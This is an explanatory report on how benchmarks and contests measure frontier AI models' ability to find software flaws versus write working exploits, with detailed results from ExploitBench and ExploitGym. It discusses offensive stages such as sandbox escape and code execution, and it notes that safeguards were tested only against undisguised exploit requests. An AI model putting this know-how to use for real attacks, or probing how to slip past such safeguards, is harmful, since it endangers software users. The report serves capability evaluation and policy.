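# Evaluating Exploit Writing Separately from Vulnerability Discovery in Frontier AI Models

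## From a software flaw to a working attack

AI developers and government institutes test how well AI models can attack computer systems, and much of this testing concerns bug finding and exploit writing. Bug finding means searching software for flaws that an attacker could use. Exploit writing means turning such a flaw into code or input that makes the system do something it should forbid. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) treats crashing a program and taking control of it as different capabilities, which also require different skills from human experts.

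A single "cyber score" hides the difference between crashing a program and taking it over. Two models could pass the same share of a mixed set of security tasks, one mostly by crashing programs and the other mostly by taking them over. A user whose program crashes loses a few minutes' work, but if an attacker takes control of the program, the user may lose everything on the disk and the attacker may go on to other machines. A sensible developer would therefore not release the two models on the same terms.

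The two abilities have also improved at different rates. In March 2026, Anthropic researchers described the company's Claude Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". A month later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a newer Anthropic model had taken hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Anthropic did not make that model generally available at first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried more about the model's ability to turn complex flaws into complete attacks than about its skill at finding those flaws.

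So a decision about who could use a model was based largely on exploit writing. Whether that basis was sound depends on whether evaluators can measure the stages of an attack separately, what the measurements show, and what should follow from them. Developers partly answer the last question with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards.

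### One flaw, followed through

A hypothetical program for viewing scanned documents reads the length of each document's title from the file and uses that number without checking it. A person or an AI model reviewing the code notices the missing check.

The reviewer has now found a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Carlini and colleagues call a vulnerability "only a potential weakness", and a reviewer who has only read the code may be wrong that even a potential weakness exists, since some other part of the program might catch the bad figure before it does any harm.

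To check whether the flaw is real, the reviewer makes a document with a false figure and opens it, and the viewer crashes. That document is a proof of concept, an input that shows a vulnerability is real, often by crashing the program, without giving an attacker control. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, count producing one among the hardest steps towards an exploit, because it requires locating the flaw, understanding what triggers it and learning to trigger it on demand. But this document only closes the viewer, so nobody can use it to steal anything.

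(How much a crash matters does depend on the program. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that would let a stranger crash a machine over the network, again and again. For a company that relies on the machine, that is an attack already, with no further stage needed.)

With more work, the reviewer produces a document that leaves the viewer running but makes it display part of another document the user had open earlier. This is an exploit primitive, a limited capability gained from a vulnerability, such as reading memory that should be inaccessible. Another primitive might let the document's author change a value in memory.

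One primitive is seldom enough, because the makers of modern software expect it to contain flaws and build in mitigations, defences that make flaws harder to exploit. Some mitigations shuffle the layout of memory each time a program starts, so that an attacker cannot predict where anything is. Others confine the program to a sandbox, a walled-off area from which it cannot touch the rest of the computer. A hardened target is a system running with its production defences on. Carlini and colleagues observe that a single vulnerability in such a target often allows just one forbidden action, which is not much use alone.

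Many flaws never get past this stage. The same researchers' model found one in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines separate on shared hardware. The flaw allowed writing to memory that should have been off limits, but the model could not turn it into a working exploit.

Suppose the viewer's flaw does go further, and opening the document makes the computer run instructions that the document's author chose. Security specialists call this arbitrary code execution. The document is now an exploit, which is code or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the system should forbid. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, describing a vulnerability as "not yet an attack" and exploitation as the step that gives it a concrete effect on security.

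Code execution is usually the goal in tests, but an attacker may need to go further. The attacker's code runs with the viewer's permissions, so if a sandbox confines the viewer, the attacker controls little else and may need a second flaw to escape. An exploit can also do harm without running any new code. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous cyber abilities, describes a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device through which an app with permission only to read text messages could alter or delete them.

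The document also may not work every time. If it took over the viewer on one attempt in five and crashed it on the other four, it would be good enough for a demonstration. An attacker, however, may get only one chance, because a victim who sees the viewer crash may not open the document again and may well report it. Cheng and colleagues note that stability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell. The trade term for the whole process of turning a vulnerability into an exploit that an attacker could rely on is "weaponization"; a plainer name is "exploit writing".

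Even a dependable exploit is at first only a document on its author's disk. To rob an accounting firm with it, an attacker has to learn that the firm uses this viewer, get an employee to open the document, avoid setting off the firm's alarms, and find a way from the employee's computer to the one that holds the accounts. Xiao and colleagues note that in real campaigns, finding targets, delivering the exploit and evading detection all take additional time and resources. They add that exploit writing was historically the step most limited by scarce expertise.

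Not every attack goes through all these stages. Some vulnerabilities are logic flaws, where the code has no memory error but does something its designers didn't intend, such as a login page that lets in a visitor who never gave a password. Someone who finds that flaw has almost exploited it already. The gap between finding and exploiting a flaw is widest for memory errors in hardened software, where evaluators have done the most to measure it.

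### Zero-days and N-days

The flaw in the viewer is a zero-day as long as the software's maintainers do not know about it, even if somebody else has known for years. NIST, the US standards institute, applies the term to the attack rather than the flaw. Its glossary defines a *zero day attack* as "An attack that exploits a previously unknown hardware, firmware, or software vulnerability."

Once the maintainers announce the flaw or publish a fixed version, it becomes an N-day vulnerability, where N is the number of days since then. Computers that still run the old viewer remain vulnerable, and attackers can now find the flaw more easily because the fix shows where it is.

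Xiao and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because a large share of actual harm comes through them in the "patch gap", the interval between the release of a fix and its installation on people's machines. Defenders used to have some time to install a patch before attacks began. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had issued the relevant patch. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 vulnerability, took about two weeks to appear, and when the security company Mandiant studied 25 N-days in 2020, 16 of them had taken a month or more to exploit. A model that writes exploits quickly shortens that time, even if it finds no new flaws.

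Evaluators use N-days and zero-days for different purposes. They already know where an N-day flaw is, so they can show it to the model and measure exploit writing alone. In a zero-day trial, the model usually has to find the flaw too, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, it cannot have learned about the flaw in training, because nobody had found it yet.

### Mitigations and safeguards

A mitigation is part of the software under attack, such as memory shuffling in the document viewer, whereas a safeguard is a measure that a developer takes to limit harm from its AI model, such as having a chatbot refuse to help attack the viewer. Safeguards can apply to the model itself or to the service through which people reach it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several, including training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic monitoring of what it does, and a programme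 that gives vetted security professionals wider access.

Test designers can switch either the model's safeguards or the target software's mitigations on or off. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the safeguards disabled, then varied the mitigations. Disabling safeguards is common practice in capability testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the purpose is to measure what the underlying model can do, which refusals would hide. The results therefore describe the model itself rather than what a member of the public could get out of the released product. Turning off mitigations makes the target easier to attack than the one a real attacker would face, so success may overstate the threat to software in ordinary use.

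### Four kinds of test

Evaluators test a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its context and runs it as an agent. The score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Apart from the harness, tests differ mainly in how much the evaluator decides in advance.

Capture-the-flag puzzles have the most decided in advance. In the version Anthropic describes, the model gets a fictional scenario and is told that a piece of secret text, the flag, is on another machine. It has to break in and fetch the text by any method. The designers have planted a weakness and know that a solution exists, and the flag makes success easy to check. The main drawback is that even expert-level puzzles test particular skills in isolation, as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out. OpenAI has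 retired its capture-the-flag set because of saturation, meaning that scores are so high that the test no longer separates strong models.

To build a benchmark from real past flaws, evaluators choose vulnerabilities that maintainers have already patched, rebuild the old software and give it to the model to attack. They specify the flaw, the version of the program and the test of success. Some benchmarks supply a crashing input, some supply the patch, and some require only a crash. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, a 2026 paper on attacks against the core of an operating system, specifies the vulnerability, the platform and the exact primitive that the model must reach in each task. That precision makes benchmarks built from past flaws the best way to isolate exploit writing. Their weak point is contamination, which is exposure in training to a test's answers or to material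 that reveals them, because past flaws have public write-ups and some have public exploits.

A cyber range tests a whole attack in a simulated network, where an agent must take many steps, moving from machine to machine towards a goal. AISI builds ranges because real intrusions chain together dozens of steps and can take human experts days or weeks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The evaluator fixes the network, the starting position and the goal, and leaves the planning to the model. The ranges AISI used to test Mythos Preview had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. A model might cross such a network by taking advantage of weak configurations alone, so a good result does not necessarily show that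 it can write an exploit for hardened software.

Expert-led trials on current software specify little beyond the target and the objective. OpenAI's specialists gave a model the source code of a widely used browser, some standard research tools and the instruction to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Irregular's FrontierCyber tests similarly give a model a security objective on a real product, with no planted flaw or prepared route. These trials come closer than any other evaluation to what an attacker would do with the model. But evaluators have to withhold the details while the flaws remain unpatched, so outsiders can check little of the work. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a model that produces no exploit may have missed every flaw, found one it couldn't exploit, or spent its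 time on a target that had none within reach.

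## What bug-finding contests and benchmarks score

Discovering a vulnerability means finding a flaw without already knowing where it is, and then showing that it is real. A computer can check the demonstration much more easily than the search, so most evaluators ask for a proof of concept and accept a crash. Evaluators differ widely in how much searching they leave to the contestant. Some describe the flaw, some name the source files to read, and some provide a whole program with no hints.

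### DARPA's two contests

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has run two contests for automated security systems, nine years apart. Only the first measured anything close to exploit writing.

The Cyber Grand Challenge ended in Las Vegas in August 2016, when seven systems competed for nearly $4 million in prizes. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) named Mayhem the presumptive winner. The contest predates large language models, but its rules are still useful to study because the organisers made them stricter partway through.

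In *House Rules* (2018), Price, Zhivich and colleagues explain the scoring, which they helped to design. Each system received small network programs with planted flaws. For each program, it had to produce a repaired version and a "proof of vulnerability", an input showing that the flaw was real. In the qualifying round, any input that crashed the program counted as proof.

In the final, an ordinary crash earned nothing. To meet the new standard, a system had to demonstrate one of two exploit primitives, neither of which is a finished attack. The first was to crash the program with two numbers, agreed beforehand with the organisers, in particular processor registers. One of these registers holds the address of the next instruction, so a system that could put a chosen number there could redirect the program. The organisers treated this as a stand-in for running code on someone else's machine.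 The second was to read four bytes from a region of memory filled with fresh random data, as a stand-in for stealing a secret.

The systems managed one or the other on only 20 of the 82 sets of programs in the final, even though the people who wrote the programs had to show that every planted flaw was exploitable. On the other 62, the systems may have failed at exploit writing, but they may also have missed the flaw or faced a rival's repaired copy.

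The final ranking is even harder to interpret. For each program in each round, a system's score was the product of three numbers: a measure of how well its own copy kept working, a 2 if that copy had resisted attack or a 1 if not, and one plus the share of rivals it had successfully attacked. A system that did nothing would still score 2 on any program that nobody broke. According to Communications of the ACM, the highest scorer finished less than 11% ahead of the lowest. Attacks also didn't have to be reliable, since failed attempts carried no penalty. Price and colleagues mention one system that sometimes guessed at the secret data and was right once.

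Contestants in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ended in August 2025, combined language models with conventional tools and worked on real open-source software into which the organisers had planted flaws. The AIxCC (2025) scoring guide defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the software through one of the small test programs supplied with it. A system could earn points in four ways.

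| Submission | Most it could earn |
|---|---|
| An input that reliably reproduces a crash | 2 points |
| A patch that stops every known crash from a flaw and breaks nothing else | 6 points |
| A correct verdict on whether a bug report is genuine | 1 point |
| A correct pairing of crash, patch and report | Half the crash and patch points, plus up to 3 |

The first three lost value over time, falling to half by the deadline, and a wrong pairing lost as many points as a right one earned. The organisers then multiplied the total by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate. This penalty grew slowly at first as accuracy fell. A system that was wrong half the time kept about 94% of its points, and one that was wrong three times in four kept 68%.

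DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems also found 18 real flaws, one of which the software's maintainers discovered independently, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares this with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is loose because, according to the AIxCC results slides, the $152 is the average for a successful submission of any kind, including a verdict on somebody else's bug report. The slides also list total spending on computing and language models as $359,000, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct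 flaws, planted and real. A single team would have spent less per flaw, since several teams could find the same one. Neither figure includes the cost of an exploit, because no contestant had to write one.

The organisers designed the 2025 scoring to reward help for people who maintain open-source software. Maintainers need to know about a flaw and how to fix it, but they don't need a working attack, so the rules suit that purpose. The search was also far more realistic than in 2016, covering 54 million lines of code instead of tiny made-up services. But a flaw that could only crash a program earned the same two points as one that could give an attacker control of the machine. The rise from 20 of 82 in 2016 to 54 of 63 in 2025 therefore does not show whether machines got better at exploitation.

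### Benchmarks built on past flaws

CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in open-source software, is the most widely quoted test of AI bug finding. The model receives the vulnerable code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that crashes that version but not the patched one. Because the model is given the description, the task is mostly to reproduce a known flaw, and it involves less discovery than the benchmark's reputation suggests.

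In June 2026, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* listed CyberGym scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber (an OpenAI model specialised for security work), 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The top two were about 27 tasks apart. CyberGym is therefore close to saturation, and OpenAI left it out of the four public benchmarks it used to assess GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities.

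SEC-bench Pro, which OpenAI did include, gives fewer hints. The version from May 2026 has 183 flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the engines that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version with 344 flaws, 137 of them in the Linux kernel. The model is told which source files to read, what type of flaw to look for and what type of error to produce, but not where in those files the flaw is. It has 90 minutes and may not use fuzzers, which run a program on random variations of an input until something breaks.

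On the larger version, GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the tasks. It solved 77% of those on Linux, but only 48% on the JavaScript engine V8 and 44% on another, SpiderMonkey. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to how inputs reach the flaws. A program can make requests of the kernel directly, but a script can reach a flaw deep in a JavaScript engine only by putting the engine into an unusual internal state.

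OpenAI has published higher scores from its own runs on the benchmark. In June it reported 63.1% for GPT-5.5 and 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, later reported 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for Astra. By contrast, the GPT-5.5 runs by Lee and colleagues succeeded on only 46% of the tasks in the two JavaScript engines. The sets of flaws differed, and the run settings may have too. How the answers are marked also affects the scores, more than one might expect.

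### Which crash counts

If a model has to trigger one particular flaw, the grader must decide whether that flaw or another caused the crash. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of deciding, and GPT-5.5's score on the 137 Linux tasks varied widely with the method. It had 116 successes when every crash counted, but only 52 under CyberGym's rule, which counts only crashes that disappear in the patched version. After checking by hand, the researchers settled on 106.

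The crash-only rule gives too much credit because models often crash the program in an unrelated way. Weaker models do this more often, so the rule inflates their scores more. On V8, Claude Opus 4.6 produced crashes on 42 tasks, but the intended flaw caused the crash in only 23.

The before-and-after rule also rejects correct answers. Sometimes the official patch leaves a closely related flaw in place, so a valid input still crashes the patched program. Sometimes the patched program handles the input safely but exits with an error code that the rule does not accept. When Lee and colleagues applied the rule to browser engines and a kernel, it rejected 204 of 464 correct answers across all the models. CyberGym's own scores may be off by much less, because most of its software is less messy. Still, the result suggests that a strong model has solved some of the CyberGym tasks it appears to fail.

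Lee and colleagues address this problem by running each input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions and having a language model judge the evidence. They report that 99.1% of the answers the judge accepted were correct, and that it accepted 97.2% of the correct answers. They found no errors on the two browser engines.

OpenAI used the public grader for GPT-5.6 Sol's system card and concluded that it did not reliably identify whether a crash originated in the intended source files. For Astra, OpenAI added a second AI agent that reviews how the model reached its answer and checks whether repairing those files stops the crash. It also reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer. OpenAI's conclusion about the grader is hard to reconcile with a perfect record on browser engines. Perhaps stronger models produce crashes that are harder to attribute, or the two groups were running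 different versions of the grader. Either way, part of the apparent rise from 63.1% to 85.4% may come from the change in grading.

Even with perfect attribution, a benchmark can fail a model for finding a real flaw other than the one the task targets. While building and running SEC-bench Pro, the researchers found two zero-days in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. A model that submitted either one as its answer to a task would have failed that task.

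### What a crash leaves open

A correctly attributed crash is still weak evidence of danger. Evaluators usually compile the target with extra checks that stop the program when it first uses memory illegally or violates one of the programmers' assumptions. SEC-bench Pro accepts both kinds of stop in browser engines. The version people install lacks most of these checks, so the same input might crash the program, corrupt something useful to an attacker, or have no noticeable effect.

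Who can trigger a crash also matters. Only an administrator can trigger 39 of the 137 Linux flaws, and an administrator already controls the machine for most purposes. None of these benchmarks requires the model to get past the target's mitigations.

Some crashes point to serious flaws, but usually because the evaluators chose flaws already known to be serious. The V8 part of SEC-bench Pro includes 86 flaws for which Google paid bounties averaging about $18,000. Google's security staff had already judged those flaws worth paying for, so a model that triggers one shows nothing new about how serious it is. If the model had found the same flaw before anyone had assessed it, someone would still have had to work out whether an attacker could use it.

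A model's score can also fall sharply once a crash is no longer enough. GPT-5.5-Cyber, with its 85.6% on CyberGym, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, where only a working exploit counts. (The two benchmarks use different flaws, so the gap is only a rough indication.)

Crash-based scoring can also understate danger. Logic flaws, such as a login page that needs no password, usually don't cause crashes, so a model that is good at finding them could score poorly on every test described so far and still be very useful to an attacker.

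### Searching without an answer key

Counting the new flaws a model finds in current software might be a more natural test, but the result is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many flaws there are to find. Five discoveries could be nearly all of them or a tiny fraction. The count also depends on how much the evaluator spends, which programs the model searches, and luck.

In *SWE-Test*, a benchmark from September 2026, Shi, Lin and colleagues had five models look for bugs in 11 widely used programs for 12 hours each. To remove the easy finds, they first ran a fuzzer on every program for 72 hours and let the models start from where it stopped. The best model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, found seven confirmed bugs, and the other four found five, four, two and none. With duplicates removed, there were 13 different bugs.

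Half of the 18 individual finds were in a single program, a small JavaScript engine called QuickJS. No model found anything in five of the programs, including the encryption library OpenSSL. An evaluator who tested only those five would have concluded that none of the models could find bugs, while testing only QuickJS would have made the models look more capable than they did across the full set.

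Reaching more code did not guarantee finding more bugs either. In CPython, the standard version of Python, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached more new code than any other model but found no bugs, while Qwen3.8-Max-Preview reached less and found two. With counts this small, a second set of runs could easily reorder the models. The bugs also included hangs and incorrect behaviour, so they may not all have been vulnerabilities.

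The effect of spending is clearer in SEC-bench Pro, where Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 67 of the 103 V8 tasks. It solved 22% of all the tasks but 61% of those it finished. The finished tasks were probably easier, so more time would not have raised its overall score to 61%, but the 90-minute limit clearly held it back. AIxCC dealt with this problem by giving every team the same budget and ignoring anything submitted after the money ran out. That makes the contest fair, but an attacker with more money could spend more than the teams were allowed to.

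Shi and colleagues try to avoid counting bugs. For their main score, they give a model a program's source code and one branch, a point where the program takes one path or another depending on its input. The model must write an input that sends the program down the chosen path. A fuzzer has already reached each branch, so the researchers know a solution exists, but they have not published the inputs, which limits what a model could have memorized in training. In one version of the task the model can check how close it has come, while in the other it works from the code alone.

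The best model solved 55% of the 60 *SWE-Test* tasks with feedback and 50% without. Seven models averaged 36% with feedback and 19% without, so most of them relied heavily on trial and error. Now that CyberGym is saturated, these scores make *SWE-Test* the clearest candidate for an unsaturated discovery benchmark, but it measures a skill that comes before discovery, which is reaching a specified branch in a program. Most branches are harmless, and reaching them on request does not show that a model would recognise a dangerous one, let alone exploit it.

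Shi and colleagues tested only models from the DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen families. They tested none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the benchmark may leave less room for improvement than its published scores suggest.

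## Measuring exploit writing from a known flaw

An evaluator can remove the search from a test by showing the model the flaw at the start. Suppose Model A finds a flaw in every program but can exploit only a tenth of them, while Model B finds a flaw in one program in five and can exploit half of what it finds. On a test that requires both finding and exploiting flaws, both models score 10%. If the evaluator supplies the flaws, Model A still scores about 10%, but Model B scores closer to 50%, so a developer can see which model writes better exploits.

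The benchmarks ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, and ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, both from May 2026, work this way. When Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier, Cheng and colleagues knew of no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure it. According to the research group Epoch AI, many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were so close to saturation that they could hide a large difference in exploit writing.

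The two benchmarks give the model different information to start with. ExploitBench supplies the patch, which shows where the flaw is, but the model has to work out how to trigger it. ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers the flaw but normally withholds the patch, so the model has to work out what went wrong. Both scores therefore depend partly on analyzing the flaw. An attacker might start with either the patch or a triggering input, since open-source projects publish their patches and often their crash reports.

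### Sixteen capabilities in five tiers

ExploitBench consists of 41 patched flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, which also runs inside Microsoft Edge and many desktop and server programs. For each flaw, the model gets the patch, the source code from before the fix, a short description of the flaw, prebuilt copies of V8 and ordinary debugging tools. Many patches also contain a test that triggers the flaw in a basic way, which makes the early steps easier.

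V8's production mitigations stay on. The most important here is V8's own sandbox, which isolates the memory that holds a web page's JavaScript objects so that a flaw in the engine does not give an attacker direct access to the rest of the program. The target is still not a full Chrome deployment, as OpenAI notes, and Cheng and colleagues compare the highest result to taking control of a single browser tab.

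Lee and Brumley split the path from flaw to attack into 16 capabilities and group them into five tiers, numbered from 5 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

| Tier | What the model has achieved | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input runs the code that the patch changed | 2 |
| 4 | Its input triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the old version but not the fixed one | 3 |
| 3 | It has an exploit primitive that works inside V8's sandbox | 4 |
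| 2 | It has a primitive that works outside the sandbox, such as reading any part of the program's memory | 5 |
| 1 | It controls what the program does next and, at the very top, runs code of its own | 2 |

A software grader checks every capability. To test whether a model can read memory, for instance, the grader puts a random number in memory and gives credit only if the model's code returns that number. The model can submit any number of inputs and keeps credit for every capability it has shown. In the main runs, each model had three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of reasoning and one action. The results below give the number of flaws, out of 41, on which at least one of the three attempts reached each level.

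| Model | Triggered the flaw (tier 4) | Primitive inside the sandbox (tier 3) | Primitive outside the sandbox (tier 2) | Ran its own code (top of tier 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Three more models (Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5) each triggered between 5 and 16 flaws and got no further. Tier 5 hardly distinguishes the models, because every model ran the patched code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. This is fairly easy to do when the patch is provided.

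Mythos Preview was the only model to run its own code in the main runs. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when Lee and Brumley replaced their harness with OpenAI's. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, and Cheng and colleagues report that the benchmark's authors then verified the results and transcripts.

An average run of Mythos Preview cost about $204, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Opus 4.7. Three Mythos Preview runs on each of 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total, or $1,400 for each flaw the model exploited, including the cost of failed runs. That is well below the $10,000 Google offers to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws against the version of V8 then in use. The comparison is rough because the benchmark tests an old version of V8 that never changes.

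### Where the models stop

The same counts give each model's success rate at each step among the flaws where it completed the previous one. Mythos Preview had a primitive inside the sandbox on 35 flaws and one outside it on 21, so it got past the sandbox on 60% of those 35 flaws. Opus 4.7 had a primitive inside the sandbox on 12 flaws and got past the sandbox on none of them.

Even with only 12 flaws, luck is unlikely to explain the difference. If Opus 4.7 could get past the sandbox 60% of the time, the chance of it failing on all 12 would be 0.4¹², or about one in 60,000. This calculation assumes the flaws are equally hard. The 12 were the ones Opus 4.7 got furthest with, so they were probably among the easier ones, which makes its failure stronger evidence of a real difference. Its true success rate could still be above zero, since a model that could get past the sandbox on one such flaw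 in five would fail on all 12 about 7% of the time.

Lee and Brumley describe Mythos Preview's success rate at escaping the sandbox as "essentially 1", but their own counts give 60% (21 of 35 flaws). They seem to have included only the 21 flaws where the model had already escaped, which guarantees a rate of 1. The corrected figure makes the sandbox the hardest step for Mythos Preview, the strongest model, as well. The model turned 35 of 37 triggered flaws into a primitive, and ran its own code for 18 of the 21 flaws where it escaped the sandbox.

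The weaker models divide into two groups. Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM 5.1 could trigger flaws but rarely or never turned them into anything useful. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly built primitives but then got stuck at the sandbox. Gemini 3.1 Pro built a primitive for 16 flaws and Kimi K2.6 for none, but the two would look fairly similar on a test that counted only crashes, because Gemini triggered 23 flaws and Kimi 16.

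Lee and Brumley argue that the models were limited by ability rather than time. Failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas most would have reached the 300-turn limit if time had been the constraint. A second set of runs, in which the harness prompted models to keep going, gives this view some support. GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 flaws, up from 13, but persistence made no visible difference to the harder step of getting past the sandbox, which the model managed on only one flaw, down from two.

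The publicly available models did best on flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for running programs in a browser. They did much worse on flaws in the part of V8 that rewrites JavaScript into faster machine code while a page is running, where a model has to reason about several stages of rewriting and when each one happens. Mythos Preview's 18 exploits covered both types of flaw.

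### A secret to retrieve

ExploitGym covers much more software. Its original version has 898 tasks: 520 flaws in ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Most of the ordinary programs come from the same collection as CyberGym. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild them without the extra checks used in crash-based grading, because those checks would have blocked any exploit.

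The model gets the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and the crashing input. It also gets access to a separate copy of the target, where the evaluators have stored a freshly generated secret. The only way to read the secret is to run code with privileges that the target should never grant. To succeed, the model must submit the right secret, and an AI judge must then determine that the exploit used the supplied flaw rather than another.

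In the main runs, each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with the target's mitigations switched off. Each model ran in its recommended harness, which was its developer's own for every model except GLM-5.1. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, Claude Opus 4.6 on 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12, Opus 4.7 on 7 and GLM-5.1 on 4. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, which may explain a little of its lead over GPT-5.5.

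On the Linux kernel, however, GPT-5.5 led with 22 successful tasks to Mythos Preview's 12, and no other model succeeded on more than one. Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as an especially strong sign of advanced ability because other processes constantly disturb the kernel's memory, small configuration changes can alter its behaviour, and a crash leaves the attacker with little information about what went wrong.

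They also describe V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs, but with its sandbox switched off, V8 seems to have been no harder for the two best models than the average open-source program. Mythos Preview succeeded on 21% of the tasks in each group, and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 14% of the ordinary-program tasks and 15% of the V8 tasks.

A failure on ExploitGym is harder to interpret than a success. Some of the flaws may not be exploitable, and nobody has a working exploit for every task. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after deciding that a flaw would not lead to an exploit. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 minutes for the older Opus 4.6, which solved twice as many tasks. Some models also refused tasks. GPT-5.4 refused 36 even though OpenAI had lifted its safeguards for the study, because a model can still refuse in ways it learned in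 training.

When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's usual safeguards back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task. In 88% of cases, the safeguards blocked it before it took any action. They tested only the benchmark's standard prompts, which openly ask for an exploit, so the result is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a disguised request.

### The effect of mitigations

Wang and colleagues then turned on standard mitigations and reran the tasks that each model had solved. The mitigations included V8's sandbox and memory shuffling for all three kinds of target. In each cell below, the left number is how many tasks the model solved with the mitigations off, and the right number is how many of those it solved again with them on.

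| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models had solved 38 tasks between them, but solved none of those with the mitigations on. So the mitigations stopped most of the attacks, including nearly all of those by the weaker models. They also widened the gap between the top two models. Mythos Preview solved about 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 with the mitigations off, and more than twice as many with them on. On V8, the ratio rose from 1.4 to nearly 6. This helps explain why the two models look fairly close in ExploitGym's main results but far apart on ExploitBench, where the mitigations are always on.

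Mythos Preview can exploit at least 45 of the 898 flaws when the mitigations are on. The true number may be higher, because nobody reran the 741 tasks it had failed. Most of them would surely have stayed unsolved, since a mitigation does not make a flaw easier to exploit. But a model that fails a task on one attempt may solve it on the next, so Mythos Preview might have solved some of them on a second attempt, even with the mitigations on.

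The size of the drop is unreliable for a related reason. If a model could exploit each of 100 flaws half the time and the mitigations had no effect, its first run would solve about 50. A rerun of only those 50 with the mitigations on would solve about 25, and it would look as if the mitigations had stopped half the attacks. A rerun of all 100 would again solve about 50. The fall from 157 to 45 therefore probably overstates what the mitigations did. To find out by how much, an evaluator would have to rerun the solved tasks with the mitigations still off.

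ExploitBench gives a full success rate with mitigations on, because every model attempted every flaw in that condition. Mythos Preview's rate there was 18 out of 41, or 44%, while the ExploitGym rerun establishes only a minimum of 17 out of 185 V8 tasks, or 9%. Chance can explain only part of that difference. ExploitBench allowed three attempts and supplied the patch, and its flaws come from the V8 Exploit Tracker, which probably over-represents exploitable flaws. Many of ExploitGym's V8 flaws come from automatic fuzzing, and Wang and colleagues found that models exploited those less often than flaws reported by people. Each percentage describes that benchmark's set of flaws and should not be read as the chance of exploiting a new V8 flaw.

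### Partial credit or one outcome

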